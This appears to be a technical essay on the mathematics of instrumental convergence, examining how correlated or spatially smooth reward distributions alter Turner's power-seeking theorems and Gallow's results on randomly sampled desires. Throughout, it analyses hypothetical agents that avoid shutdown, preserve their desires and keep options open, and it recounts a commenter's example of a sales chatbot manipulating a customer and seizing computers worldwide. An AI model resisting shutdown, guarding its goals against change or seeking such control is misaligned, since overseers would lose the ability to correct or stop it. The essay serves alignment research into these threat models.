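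Permuting the weights doesn't change how many are positive, so every reward function in an orbit favours gathering resources if at least one weight is positive, and none does if all the weights are negative. If there are k resources and each weight is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the probability that at least one is positive is 1 − 1/2^k, which is 3/4 for two resources and over 99.9 per cent for ten. Designers are even less likely to make every weight negative, since they usually reward things they want, but they might do so if they wanted an agent to reduce waste or pollution.

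One reader objected that negative weights would not always make an agent passive. In a competitive game, an agent trying to run down its resources might first attack its opponent to prevent interference. The reader recalled that in losing chess, where players try to lose, the early moves look much like those of ordinary chess. Turner answered that the example assumed a fixed opponent, and that in normal StarCraft an agent can use up its small starting stock of resources on one or two units.

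The reader replied that this made the game an unusually simple case. With a large starting stock, even an agent playing alone would have a reason to put up more buildings so it could spend faster. Turner agreed that other games could give different results and said the example was never meant as a general rule about negative weights. The reader's point is good because an agent that wants less of something can still need control over what happens to it, and we can't tell how much from the sign of a weight. The StarCraft result holds because spending a small stock takes almost no effort.

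The two also discussed whether constructing buildings in order to spend resources counts as seeking power. The reader suggested this could depend on the discount rate, because the buildings give the agent more options soon but use up resources it could have kept for later. Turner thought the intuition came from the limits of real agents. An optimal agent has already compared every possible future, but an agent that has to search for good plans benefits from situations where they are easy to find.

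These predictions about StarCraft go beyond what the theorems prove, because they concern what training would produce. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the analysis of feature-based rewards, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the analysis treats a reward function as the trained agent's goal. In practice, reward is mostly a signal that training uses to adjust a network. It need not become the network's goal, and trained policies are not optimal.

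The note doesn't change the mathematics, but it limits what the mathematics can describe. The results apply to any agent that picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of features, wherever its weights came from. Turner has suggested that the power-seeking theorems are more informative about the utilities an agent uses internally when it plans. If so, the relevant features are the concepts the agent plans with, which may differ greatly from a designer's list of features.

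### Outcomes in the middle

When features are measurements rather than categories, counting the distinct feature vectors on each branch is no longer enough. Each outcome the agent can reach is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The weights of a linear reward define a direction in this space, and the best outcome is the point furthest in that direction.

An outcome halfway between two others can never beat both, and the same holds for any average of reachable points. Suppose that x is a weighted average of the points x₁ to xₘ, so that x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₘxₘ, where the λs are positive and sum to 1. Then

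w · x = λ₁(w · x₁) + … + λₘ(w · xₘ).

Outcome x is therefore optimal only when all the points in the average tie with it. Extreme points are the reachable points that are not averages of other reachable points. They are the corners of the smallest convex shape containing all the reachable points. If there are finitely many outcomes, each extreme point is uniquely optimal for some weights, because a flat surface can separate it from the rest.

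Suppose an agent can choose between a cold room, a mild one and a hot one, and its reward is linear in temperature. Whatever the weight on temperature, the cold room or the hot one will be best. A reward that favors the mild room needs another feature, such as the square of the temperature. If temperature is measured from the mild room, so that the rooms are at −1, 0 and 1, adding this feature puts them at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and all three are extreme points. If every direction of the weight vector is equally likely, the mild room is best with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 3/8.

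When every direction is equally likely, a branch's probability of being optimal is the share of directions in which it extends further than the other branch. With two features, a corner of the convex shape with an angle of θ degrees is the best outcome with probability (180 − θ)/360. The mild room is at a right-angled corner, so its probability is 1/4.

These probabilities depend on the units of measurement. If the squared temperature counts for ten times as much, the rooms' features become (−1, 10), (0, 0) and (1, 10), and the mild room's probability rises to about 47 per cent. Changing the units never turns a middle outcome into an extreme point, so the result about averages is more robust than the probabilities.

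The number of outcomes on a branch can be a very poor guide to the share of linear goals that favour it. Suppose the left branch offers three outcomes at the corners of a large triangle, and the right branch offers a thousand that all lie inside it. Every linear goal strictly favours the left branch, unless all its weights are zero, in which case it is indifferent. If each outcome's reward were instead drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the right branch would contain the best outcome with probability 1,000/1,003.

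If each list of feature weights is as likely as its negative, a shutdown branch with only one outcome, x, is strictly optimal with probability at most 1/2. Let r be any outcome that survival makes available. Reversing the signs of the weights reverses the comparison between x and r, so x beats r with probability at most 1/2. To be strictly optimal, x must beat r and every other survival outcome, which can't be more likely than beating r alone. This bound doesn't require the branches to match or the features to be symmetric.

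The probability that shutdown is optimal falls further below 1/2 as the survival outcomes spread over a wider angle, viewed from x. With two features, if the outcomes span an angle of ψ degrees, where ψ is less than 180, this probability is (180 − ψ)/360. If the outcomes surround x, shutdown is never strictly optimal.

The grid where going up leads only to (0, 1) follows the same formula. If going right led only to (1, 0), each direction would be optimal half the time. If the agent can also reach (2, 0) by going right, the probability that going up is optimal falls to about 45 per cent. Adding (2, 1) lowers it to 37.5 per cent. Adding another thousand cells inside the triangle formed by (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) would not change it.

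With more features, the range of possible results is wider. Suppose survival offers ten outcomes and shutdown scores zero on every feature:

- If each survival outcome raises a different feature, shutdown is best only when all ten weights are negative, which has probability 1/1,024.
- If all ten raise the same feature by different amounts, shutdown is best with probability 1/2.
- If some raise that feature and others lower it, shutdown is never strictly best.

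If the rewards for all eleven outcomes were independent and identically distributed, the probability would be 1/11. Linear goals can therefore favour survival much more strongly than the original theorems suggest, or hardly at all. A designer who knows only how many things a surviving agent could do can't tell which case applies. Very smooth random rewards are nearly linear over short distances, so outcomes in the middle also tend not to be optimal under them.

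### Rewards over whole histories

Rewards for states are a restricted kind of goal, because only the discounted number of visits to each state counts. A less restricted goal could assign any value to any history, including values that depend on the order of events. Turner found that removing this restriction can greatly strengthen or eliminate the preference for survival, depending on what a history records.

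Consider an agent that first chooses whether to shut down and then issues three more commands, each of them "left" or "right". If it stayed on, each command moves it one step along a track. If it shut down, nothing moves, but a log still records the commands. Each distinguishable outcome gets an independent reward from the same continuous distribution, and the agent picks the best. The results depend on which outcomes the reward can distinguish:

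| Reward can depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after survival | Probability that survival is optimal | The same with ten later commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full log of commands | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The sequence of observed positions | 1 | 8 | 8/9 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The final state only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 11/12 |

When reward can depend on the log, the best log is equally likely to follow shutdown or survival, because eight of the sixteen possible logs follow each. When reward ignores the log, the eight logs that follow shutdown count as one outcome, because the agent observes the same thing whatever it commands. The eight that follow survival remain distinct, since each series of commands produces a different path. When reward depends only on the final state, some of these paths also count as the same outcome. For example, "left, right, right" and "right, right, left"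 finish in the same place, and three steps along the track can end in only four positions.

According to Turner, instrumental convergence is absent for goals over histories of actions and observations, strong for goals over histories of observations, and moderate for rewards over states. The gap between the last two grows quickly with time because the number of paths along the track doubles with every step, while the number of final positions increases by one.

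Turner gives the example of an agent that flips one pixel of a black-and-white image at each step. If it flips a particular pixel first, the image freezes. With four pixels and three later steps, an agent that survives the first step can produce 4³ = 64 sequences of images, while one that freezes the image can produce only one. For every goal over observation histories, survival is at least as good as freezing under at least 64/65 of the goal's permutations.

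The same reasoning applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose one first action leaves only two pixels working, so the agent can then produce 2³ = 8 sequences, while another leaves all four working and allows 64. The larger set contains eight separate copies of the smaller one, so keeping full control is at least as good for at least 8/9 of every orbit.

If a reward function can assign any value to any history of actions, it can make any behaviour optimal. For example, a fixed pattern of twitching is optimal if histories in which the agent makes exactly those movements get reward 1 and all others get 0. If each history has an independent reward, the optimal actions follow no predictable pattern, and Turner compares them to random twitching. Turner concludes that instrumental convergence arises when agents care about what they observe or how the world turns out, and that optimisation alone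 does not produce it.

The closure condition explains why ignoring the log has this effect. With the full log, swapping the rewards of the eight shutdown logs with those of the eight survival logs turns each goal that favours one side into a goal that favours the other, so equal numbers of goals favour each side. If reward ignores the log, all eight shutdown logs must have the same reward. A goal that gives different rewards to the eight paths after survival then can't be converted this way, because the swap would give the shutdown logs different rewards. But if a goal ranks shutdown best, the reward for shutdown can still be swapped with the reward for any one of the eight paths. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has eight counterparts that favour survival.

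### The dispute over action logs

The case with a full log comes from an objection to the power-seeking theorems. A commenter writing as Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model's states include the blog's contents, different sequences of actions always lead to different states. The states then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With independent rewards, all the states reachable at a given time have the same POWER. Ofer argued that POWER therefore depends on arbitrary choices about what to include in a state, unless one chooses the reward distribution carefully.

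Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021) that these choices are not arbitrary. The model's states follow from how the environment behaves, how the agent's observations are encoded (as game screens or camera images, for example), and which outputs the agent can act through. Turner therefore rejects the suggestion that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost is really five googolplex different terminal states, because this is a factual claim about the agent's inputs and it is false. If it were true, designers could write reward functions that distinguished all those ways of dying, and optimal policies really would tend to make the agent die at once.

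Another commenter, Adam, thought that this only moved the arbitrary choice to the design of the inputs and outputs. Describing Pac-Man with just three states (the start, death and a single state for living happily ever after) would remove survival's advantage. Turner did not claim that every problem has one correct encoding. Making a prediction requires considering the encodings that designers might really use, deciding which goals are likely under each, and then applying the theory.

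Ofer then proposed a sales chatbot whose state contains everything it and the customer have written. If the record still grows after the customer closes the browser window, every series of messages leads to a different state. Turner accepted that POWER would be constant and said there would be no instrumental convergence in this case. Ofer found that hard to believe, because a sufficiently capable chatbot rewarded for payments might write a message that manipulated the customer, took control of computers around the world and prevented anyone from interfering.

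Turner answered that one reward function with this result does not show that most have it. If each state corresponds to exactly one series of messages, the model has the same structure as an agent that writes one string after another, and under independent rewards every string is equally likely to be optimal. Ofer, who had never claimed that most reward functions would favour a takeover, thought the relevant question was what an agent would do under the goals it was likely to have, and that goals with shorter descriptions should be more likely.

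Both are right about the mathematics, but another of Ofer's examples shows where they differ. Adding a device that only records the agent's actions turns any environment's states into a regular tree. With independent rewards, the tendency to avoid shutdown then disappears. Ofer thought it absurd that a harmless recorder could stop an argument about dangerous agents from applying.

Turner answered by holding the goals fixed. Suppose that rewards in the original environment are independent across states and that most goals drawn this way favour avoiding shutdown. After someone adds the recorder, the same goals still exist as reward functions that ignore the record, and they favour the same actions with the same probabilities. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if one draws new goals that assign a separate reward to every possible record.

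This resolves the paradox, but it also supports Ofer's original complaint. When rewards are assumed to be independent, dividing the same situations more finely changes the results, so the assumption is not a neutral way to express ignorance about a goal. An agent's encoding determines which situations can have different rewards, but not how likely those rewards are to differ. Turner conceded that the goals people want to give agents are highly structured, and said that this structure is why one should still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

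Turner also doubted that ordinary records would behave like Ofer's device. A security camera does not record the choices of a robot that has been destroyed, so destruction still reduces the number of possible recordings, whereas Ofer's log keeps growing whatever happens to the agent. Ofer pointed out that some environments already contain such a log. In a deterministic world whose history can be run backwards, the present state reveals every earlier state, and every earlier action except where two actions would have had the same effect. Turner later agreed that such a world behaves like one with an action log if the agent observes its full state. If the agent sees only part of the state, different pasts can look the same to it, and the preference for survival can return.

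Ofer and Turner did not settle whether favouring simple goals would restore the tendency in a world with a full log. Ofer expected few simple goals to depend on the log, because it is such a small part of the environment. Turner replied that many do, including any that reward the agent when the log begins with a particular short sequence of actions.

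## How correlation between outcomes changes the choice

Ofer and Turner disagreed over whether similar situations should count as one state or as several states with independent rewards. Correlated rewards describe the cases between these two. If most goals give two outcomes nearly the same reward, having both available is better than having one, but not as good as having two unrelated outcomes. Similarity between outcomes within the larger branch weakens the tendency to preserve options, while similarity between outcomes on different branches strengthens it.

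The fork is small enough that we can calculate the probability of each choice exactly. Left leads to A, right leads to a choice between B and C, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the halls. Suppose the three rewards are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent, the agent goes right with probability 2/3. If they are correlated, standard formulas for Gaussian variables give the probability.

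### Similarity within a branch and across branches

Suppose first that B and C have correlation ρ and that A is independent of both. A is the best outcome when the differences A − B and A − C are both positive. Each difference has variance 2, and their covariance is 1 + ρ, so their correlation is (1 + ρ)/2. Two Gaussian variables with mean 0 and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Therefore

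P(A is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2)/(2π).

When ρ is −1, C's reward is always the negative of B's, so one of them is always at least average, and the agent goes right 75 per cent of the time. This falls to 67 per cent at ρ = 0, 55 per cent at 0.9 and 50 per cent at 1, where B and C are effectively one outcome. It can't fall lower, because B alone beats A half the time.

Now suppose that A and B have correlation ρ and C is independent of both. The same method gives

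P(A is best) = 1/4 + arcsin(√(1 − ρ)/2)/(2π).

This time the probability of going right rises with ρ, from 67 per cent at 0 to 72 per cent at 0.9, and approaches 75 per cent as ρ approaches 1. As ρ rises, A and B increasingly satisfy the same goals, while C is still best for goals that favour something different. At ρ = 1, A and B are equally good, so the fork becomes Tarsney's case, with C as a free extra option on the right.

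The reward for shutdown might be correlated with the reward for one of the outcomes of survival. An agent that refuses to shut down can often sit idle instead, and many goals would reward the two outcomes similarly. This makes avoiding shutdown more likely to be optimal, because the agent can get almost the same reward as it would from shutdown while keeping its other options.

These cases can all be described by a triangle with corners A, B and C. The length of each side is the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards, which is √(2 − 2ρ) for a pair with correlation ρ. An outcome with an angle of θ degrees at its corner is best with probability (180 − θ)/360, the same formula as for linear rewards with two features. If B and C are close together and A is far away, the angle at A is narrow and A is best almost half the time. If A and B are close together and C is far away,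 the angle at A is nearly a right angle and A is best only about a quarter of the time.

### Equal correlation and the value of choosing

If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, the triangle is equilateral. Each angle is 60 degrees whatever the triangle's size, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3, as under any exchangeable distribution. But the triangle shrinks as the correlation rises, and so does the benefit of having a choice.

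The better of B and C is worth their average plus half the distance between them. The average has expected value 0, and the difference B − C is Gaussian with standard deviation √(2 − 2ρ), so

E[max(B, C)] = √((1 − ρ)/π).

This is also the POWER of the right hall. The left hall has POWER 0, the mean reward of A. A correlation of 0.9 affects POWER and the agent's choice differently, depending on which outcomes it links:

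| Pairs with correlation 0.9 (others independent) | Probability of going right | POWER of the right hall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.56 |
| B and C | 55% | 0.18 |
| A and B | 72% | 0.56 |
| All three pairs | 67% | 0.18 |

POWER depends on the correlation between B and C but not on any similarity between B and A, so it captures none of the effect of similarity across branches.

The last row also holds only if keeping options open doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose going right reduces it by 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation. If the outcomes' rewards are independent, the probability of going right falls from 67 to 61 per cent. If all three correlations are 0.9, it falls from 67 to 48 per cent and the agent no longer favours the larger branch, because the rewards are so similar that a small penalty can outweigh the benefit of choosing among them.

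### Large clusters of similar outcomes

If all the outcomes are independent, a branch with 1,000 outcomes beats a single outcome 99.9 per cent of the time. If the 1,000 outcomes have correlation 0.9 with one another and the single outcome is independent of them, the branch wins about 77 per cent of the time.

Each of the 1,000 rewards can be written as √0.9 times a draw they all share plus √0.1 times a draw of its own. The agent can pick the outcome with the largest individual draw, which averages about 3.24 for 1,000 standard Gaussian draws, but multiplying by √0.1 reduces this advantage to 1.02. The agent cannot change the shared draw, and the difference between the best reward in the cluster and the reward of the single outcome has a standard deviation of about 1.38. The cluster's average advantage is therefore about 0.74 standard deviations, which gives it a 77 per cent probability of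 containing the better outcome. With three independent outcomes, the probability would be 75 per cent.

Adding more outcomes of the same kind raises the larger branch's chance of winning very slowly, because the largest of n Gaussian draws grows roughly as the square root of log n. With a million outcomes at correlation 0.9, the larger branch would win about 87 per cent of the time. To win 99 per cent of the time, it would need 99 outcomes if they were independent, but more than 10^23 at this correlation.

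When the smaller branch also has more than one outcome, correlation among the larger branch's outcomes can make the agent prefer the smaller branch. Suppose there are two outcomes on the left and three on the right. If all five are independent, the agent goes right 60 per cent of the time. If the three on the right have correlation 0.9 with one another and all other pairs are independent, it goes right only about 41 per cent of the time. The orbit theorem permits such exceptions, but someone who expected goals to follow this distribution should expect the agent to go left.

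### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists and psychologists found the same problem in models of how people choose. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed giving each option a positive value and setting the probability of choosing it to its value divided by the total value of all available options. Under this rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

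The economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample the following year, in a review of Luce's book. It involved a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The example is better known as a version with vehicles, which Blavatskyy (2023) restates. Travelers choose between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus that differs only in color is added. The red bus should take half of the blue bus's passengers and none of the car's. If travelers were evenly split at first, half should still go by car, but Luce's rule lowers the car's share to a third.

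With the car as A and the buses as B and C, this is the fork when ρ = 1. Luce's rule describes an agent that maximises utility when each option's utility is a fixed amount plus an independent random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. If the fixed amounts are equal, the utilities are exactly IID, like the rewards in the IID case, and the agent chooses each of three options a third of the time. The mathematics is correct for independent utilities, but it is a mistake to treat people's utilities for near-duplicates, such as the two buses, as independent.

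The mistake had practical consequences because conditional logit analysis, the statistical method in McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), is built on the same rule. In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) described it as the most widely used method for studying choices among several alternatives, but thought its independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They proposed a probit model instead, in which utilities are Gaussian and can be correlated. The calculations for the fork are probit calculations that assume the correlations, whereas an economist would estimate them from data.

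Another remedy is to group the options before counting them. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine a traveller who, when offered a train and any one of three differently coloured buses, picks the bus 60 per cent of the time. When all three buses are available, Luce's rule would give the train only 2/11 of choices, or 18 per cent. In their model, the traveller first chooses between the attributes "bus" and "train", then picks an option with that attribute. The train keeps 40 per cent and each bus gets 20. Grouping states into rooms had the same effect on Turner's feature-based rewards.

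Their model also covers rival options that resemble each other. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations and another flies only to the first. A traveller who is equally likely to prefer either destination and doesn't care about airlines chooses the first airline with probability 3/4, because they always choose it when they prefer the second destination and half the time when they prefer the first. The fork gives the same probability when A and B are identical.

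Gul and colleagues stress that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. Two buses that differ only in colour are duplicates for most travellers, but not for one who cares about colour. Likewise, a thousand physically similar outcomes form a cluster only if they have similar value under the agent's likely goals, so we can't tell from the environment alone how many distinct options a branch contains.

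### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* contains the most explicit philosophical use of independent goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number D(W) to each of finitely many worlds, where a world is a complete way history might go. Each act A gives world W a probability P_A(W), and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the sum of P_A(W) × D(W) over all worlds.

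Gallow calls Sia's desires "sampled randomly" if each world's value has the same expected value μ, is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short by that amount, and is independent of the other worlds' values. If the values are also Gaussian with a common standard deviation, her desires are "sampled normally".

Most of the analysis concerns what Gallow calls grand-world decisions, where each world includes a record of which act Sia chose. No world can then result from two different acts, so independence between worlds makes the expected utilities of the acts independent too. Three of Gallow's propositions concern probabilities:

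- Proposition 3: if desires are sampled randomly, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse.
- Proposition 4: if they are sampled normally, an act is more likely to be chosen in a grand-world decision the less it leaves to chance.
- Proposition 5: if they are sampled randomly, each of n acts in a grand-world decision is chosen with probability at least 1/2^(n−1).

Some readers of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to its independence condition. One expected similar worlds to have similar values, and another suggested a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Gallow had told another critic that anyone who rejected the draft's way of spreading probability over desires should propose a better one.

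With finitely many worlds, the suggestion means replacing independence with a covariance matrix K, where K_ij is the covariance between the values of worlds i and j. Normal sampling is the special case where every off-diagonal entry is zero. This change affects the three propositions differently.

### Even odds between two acts

Proposition 3 still holds when the values of the worlds are correlated, if their distribution is jointly symmetric. This means that reflecting every world's value about μ at once leaves the distribution unchanged. The difference in expected utility between two acts is a weighted sum of these values, and Gallow uses independence to show that this sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Joint symmetry is enough for this conclusion because the reflection reverses Sia's preference between the acts, so each preference has the same probability. A Gaussian distribution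 with equal means has this symmetry for every K.

Symmetry in each world separately does not make the two worlds equally likely to have the higher value. Suppose the pair (D₁, D₂) is equally likely to be (−1, 1), (0, −1) or (1, 0). Both values then have the same symmetric distribution, but D₁ is higher two-thirds of the time.

Gallow takes Proposition 3 as evidence against instrumental convergence, because it gives a plan for self-preservation no advantage over any other single plan. One commenter on the draft replied that the proposition compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about first steps. The fork supports this reply, since the agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and likewise for A and C, yet it goes right two-thirds of the time under independence.

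The commenter illustrated the point with an agent that edits a long list of numbers describing the world. It can spend its first step improving its technology, after which each edit changes a number by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The agent has the same number of actions either way, but the commenter expected most random goals to favour the improvement. Before the commenter specified equal numbers of actions, Gallow had been unsure what would happen, because being numerous counts in favour of such plans but being less predictable counts against them.

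Correlation is a reason to expect the agent to choose the improvement even when the improvement adds no options. Larger edits lead to worlds that differ more, so the values of those worlds should be less correlated. In a small example, the agent chooses between two branches with two outcomes each. The values of the two outcomes have a correlation of 0.9 on the left branch and 0 on the right, and values on different branches are uncorrelated. The agent goes right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if all four values were independent.

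### Leaving things to chance

Under normal sampling, the expected utility of act A has variance σ² times the sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds W. The sum is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain and 1/n if it spreads its probability evenly over n worlds. Averaging many independent values gives a result close to μ, so a gamble over many worlds rarely has the highest or lowest expected utility.

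With a covariance matrix, the variance becomes

P_AᵀKP_A = Σᵢ Σⱼ P_A(Wᵢ) P_A(Wⱼ) K_ij.

If a gamble has n equally likely worlds, whose values each have variance 1 and correlation ρ with one another, the gamble's expected value has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With 100 worlds, that variance is 0.01 if the values are independent and 0.901 if the correlation is 0.9. Suppose Sia can choose this gamble or either of two acts with known, unrelated results. She picks the gamble with probability 25 per cent in the independent case and 33 per cent in the correlated one. Gallow's bias against gambles almost disappears in the correlated case because it hardly matters which of many similar worlds comes about.

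An act's variance no longer determines how likely Sia is to choose it, because its covariance with each other act, P_AᵀKP_B, also matters. Suppose two acts lead for certain to worlds whose values have correlation 0.9. A third gives an even chance of two other worlds, whose values are uncorrelated with those and with each other. The third act leaves the most to chance, but Sia chooses it 44 per cent of the time and each of the others only 28 per cent. The two sure acts usually have similar values, so they split the cases in which they beat the third, as the two buses do.

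Gallow doubts that the bias supports the conclusion that Sia would want to remove unpredictable agents such as humans, partly because the attempt might itself be unpredictable. Correlation gives another reason for doubt. If Sia's desires barely distinguish the worlds that might result from human behaviour, that behaviour could make the future much harder to predict without making her much less certain how good it will be.

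### When the lower bound fails

Proposition 5 guarantees each of three acts a probability of at least 1/4 of being chosen. Its proof relies on the acts' expected utilities being independent, which ensures that learning that an act beats one rival doesn't make it less likely to beat the other. This can fail when the utilities are correlated. For example, if the value of A's world is always the average of B's and C's, Sia never strictly prefers A to both.

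The bound can fail without any exact relationship. Suppose each act leads to one world, A's value has correlation 0.95 with both B's and C's, and B's and C's have correlation 0.82 with each other. The angle at A in the triangle is then 143 degrees, and A is best only about 10 per cent of the time. With equal means and variances, the probability falls below 1/4 exactly when

ρ_AB + ρ_AC > 1 + ρ_BC.

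This happens when A resembles both B and C much more than B and C resemble each other. Recording Sia's choice in each grand world doesn't prevent it, because distinct worlds can still have similar values.

### Later choices and preserved desires

Gallow also finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later. In one example, each day she can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. With 1,001 equally uncertain and independent prizes, she waits on the first day with probability 1,000/1,001. If the later prizes have correlation 0.9 with one another and the first is independent of them, the probability drops to 77 per cent. If the first prize is equally correlated with the later ones, the probability returns to 1,000/1,001.

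Similarity also weakens one of Gallow's arguments that this bias differs from a drive for survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Because playing leads to more choices, Gallow concludes that a Sia who commits to a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to stop. But the extra plans differ mainly in how many rounds she plays. A Sia who cares only whether she ends up alive or dead stops at once if she prefers life and plays for as long as possible if she prefers death. Under a symmetric distribution, the two preferences are equally likely, so she is as likely to stop as to play.

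Desire preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, has the same structure as the fork. Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She compares one world (changed desires and a) with the better of two others (kept desires and a, or kept desires and b). If the values of the three worlds are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. If only the prize matters, she keeps her desires when she prefers b and is indifferent when she prefers a. If she breaks ties with a coin toss, she then keeps her desires with probability 3/4.

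Real desires might depend on both the prize and whether Sia's desires changed. Suppose each world's value is the sum of two independent Gaussian parts, one for each factor, and let s be the share of the variance that comes from whether her desires changed. The two worlds with prize a then have correlation 1 − s, the two worlds with kept desires have correlation s, and the cosine of the triangle's angle at "changed desires and a" is √s. If the two parts matter equally, Sia keeps her desires with probability 62.5 per cent. This probability approaches 50 per cent as the prize stops mattering, and it exceeds the 2/3 from independence only when s is below 1/4. Similarity can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for desire preservation, depending on how much Sia cares about her desires for their own sake.

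## Rewards that vary smoothly over space

The examples so far set each correlation by hand. When outcomes have positions, a single rule can set all the correlations by making rewards more similar for outcomes that are closer together. Many ordinary goals work this way. If someone wants a delivery robot to wait near the loading bay, moving it a few centimetres hardly changes how well it meets that goal. Positions can also be temperatures, bank balances or any other measurements that put some outcomes closer together than others. Under goals like these, a branch gains much more from having outcomes that are far apart than from having many outcomes.

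### The length scale

The usual model of a smooth random reward is the Gaussian process, which one of Gallow's readers suggested. A formula called a kernel gives the covariance between the rewards at any two points. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, the standard textbook, describe the squared exponential kernel as probably the most widely used in their field. For two points a distance d apart, it is

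k(d) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

Every reward then has variance 1, and we can set the mean to 0. The parameter ℓ is the length scale. Two rewards have correlation 0.88 if their states are half a length scale apart, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Rasmussen and Williams also note that, along a line, the reward rises through its average level about once every 2πℓ, or 6.3 length scales. A corridor a hundred length scales long therefore has about 16 separate stretches of above-average reward. In a corridor half a length scale long, the reward usually only rises or only falls.

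If ℓ is much smaller than the distances between outcomes, the rewards are nearly independent and the IID results apply. If ℓ is much larger than those distances, all the outcomes have nearly the same reward.

### POWER as a width

Under a Gaussian process, POWER has a geometric meaning. Let K be the covariance matrix of the rewards, with entries from the kernel, and let M be a matrix with MMᵀ = K. Multiplying M by a vector g of independent standard Gaussian draws produces rewards with the right correlations. The value of a visit distribution f is then f · Mg, which equals (Mᵀf) · g. Each option available from state s becomes a point

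t = ((1 − γ)/γ) Mᵀ(f − e_s),

where e_s removes the agent's current visit to s, and

POWER(s, γ) = E[max g · t],

with the maximum taken over all these points. Mathematicians call this average the Gaussian width of the set. The vector g picks a random direction, g · t measures how far the point t lies in that direction, and the width is the average reach of the whole set.

For a state one step from three terminal states, these points are the corners of the triangle used earlier. The width of two points is the distance between them divided by √(2π). The width of three points is the triangle's perimeter divided by 2√(2π), or about a fifth of the perimeter. A single point has width 0 wherever it lies, so a state with only one possible future has no POWER when rewards average 0. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* considers only deterministic policies, but letting the agent randomise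 would not change the width, because a mixture of points never extends further in any direction than the furthest of those points.

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, to ensure that the average optimal value exists. Gaussian rewards are unbounded, but with finitely many states the average still exists, because no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward, which has a finite average. Cutting the rewards off at ten standard deviations would satisfy the definition and change almost nothing.

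### Two outcomes against one on a line

Suppose that the fork's terminal states lie on a line, with A at −1 on the left and B and C at +1 and +2 on the right. A far-sighted agent chooses a side. The kernel gives the three correlations, and the method used earlier for a single correlation gives

P(A is best) = 1/4 + (1/2π) arcsin[(1 + ρ_BC − ρ_AB − ρ_AC) / (2√((1 − ρ_AB)(1 − ρ_AC)))].

The results for several length scales are:

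| Length scale | −1 is best | +1 is best | +2 is best | Probability of going right | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 39% | 29% | 32% | 61% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 46% | 13% | 41% | 54% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 49% | 4% | 47% | 51% | 0.04 |
| Infinite (limit) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

As the reward gets smoother, the agent stops preferring the side with two outcomes. The state at +1 lies between the other two, so it is almost never best, while the state at +2 becomes somewhat more likely to be best.

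The decline isn't always steady. If the terminal states are at −½, +½ and +4½, B is closer to A than to C. The probability of going right then starts at 67 per cent for very small ℓ, rises to 71 per cent at ℓ = 1.5, and falls to about 60 per cent at ℓ = 5 before approaching 50 at larger ℓ. At moderate length scales, A and B have similar rewards while C's remains independent, and similarity across branches favours the larger one. Smoothness reduces the larger branch's advantage only when ℓ is large enough to correlate all three rewards.

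### When the reward is nearly a slope

The limit of 50 per cent follows from how a smooth function looks from close up. Differentiating the kernel shows that the reward's slope at any point has standard deviation 1/ℓ and its curvature has standard deviation √3/ℓ². Across a distance D much shorter than ℓ, the slope changes the reward by roughly D/ℓ and the curvature by only about (D/ℓ)². The reward is therefore close to

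R(x) = a + bx,

a constant plus a slope. The constant adds the same amount to every outcome, so only the sign of b matters, and each sign is equally likely. The agent goes as far left or as far right as it can. A thousand terminal states between +1 and +2 would leave the probability of going right at 50 per cent in this limit, whereas with independent rewards they would raise it to 99.9 per cent.

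Although the reward becomes flat in this limit, the agent's choice still has a sensible limit, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which is highest. POWER does depend on the vertical scale of the rewards, so it falls to 0. In *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*, Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022) address the same flattening in regression, the task of predicting a function's unseen values from noisy measurements. They point out that a Gaussian process has a vertical scale as well as a length scale. If its variance grows as the length scale does, the functions do not flatten out, and with the squared exponential kernel the predictions approach those from fitting a polynomial.

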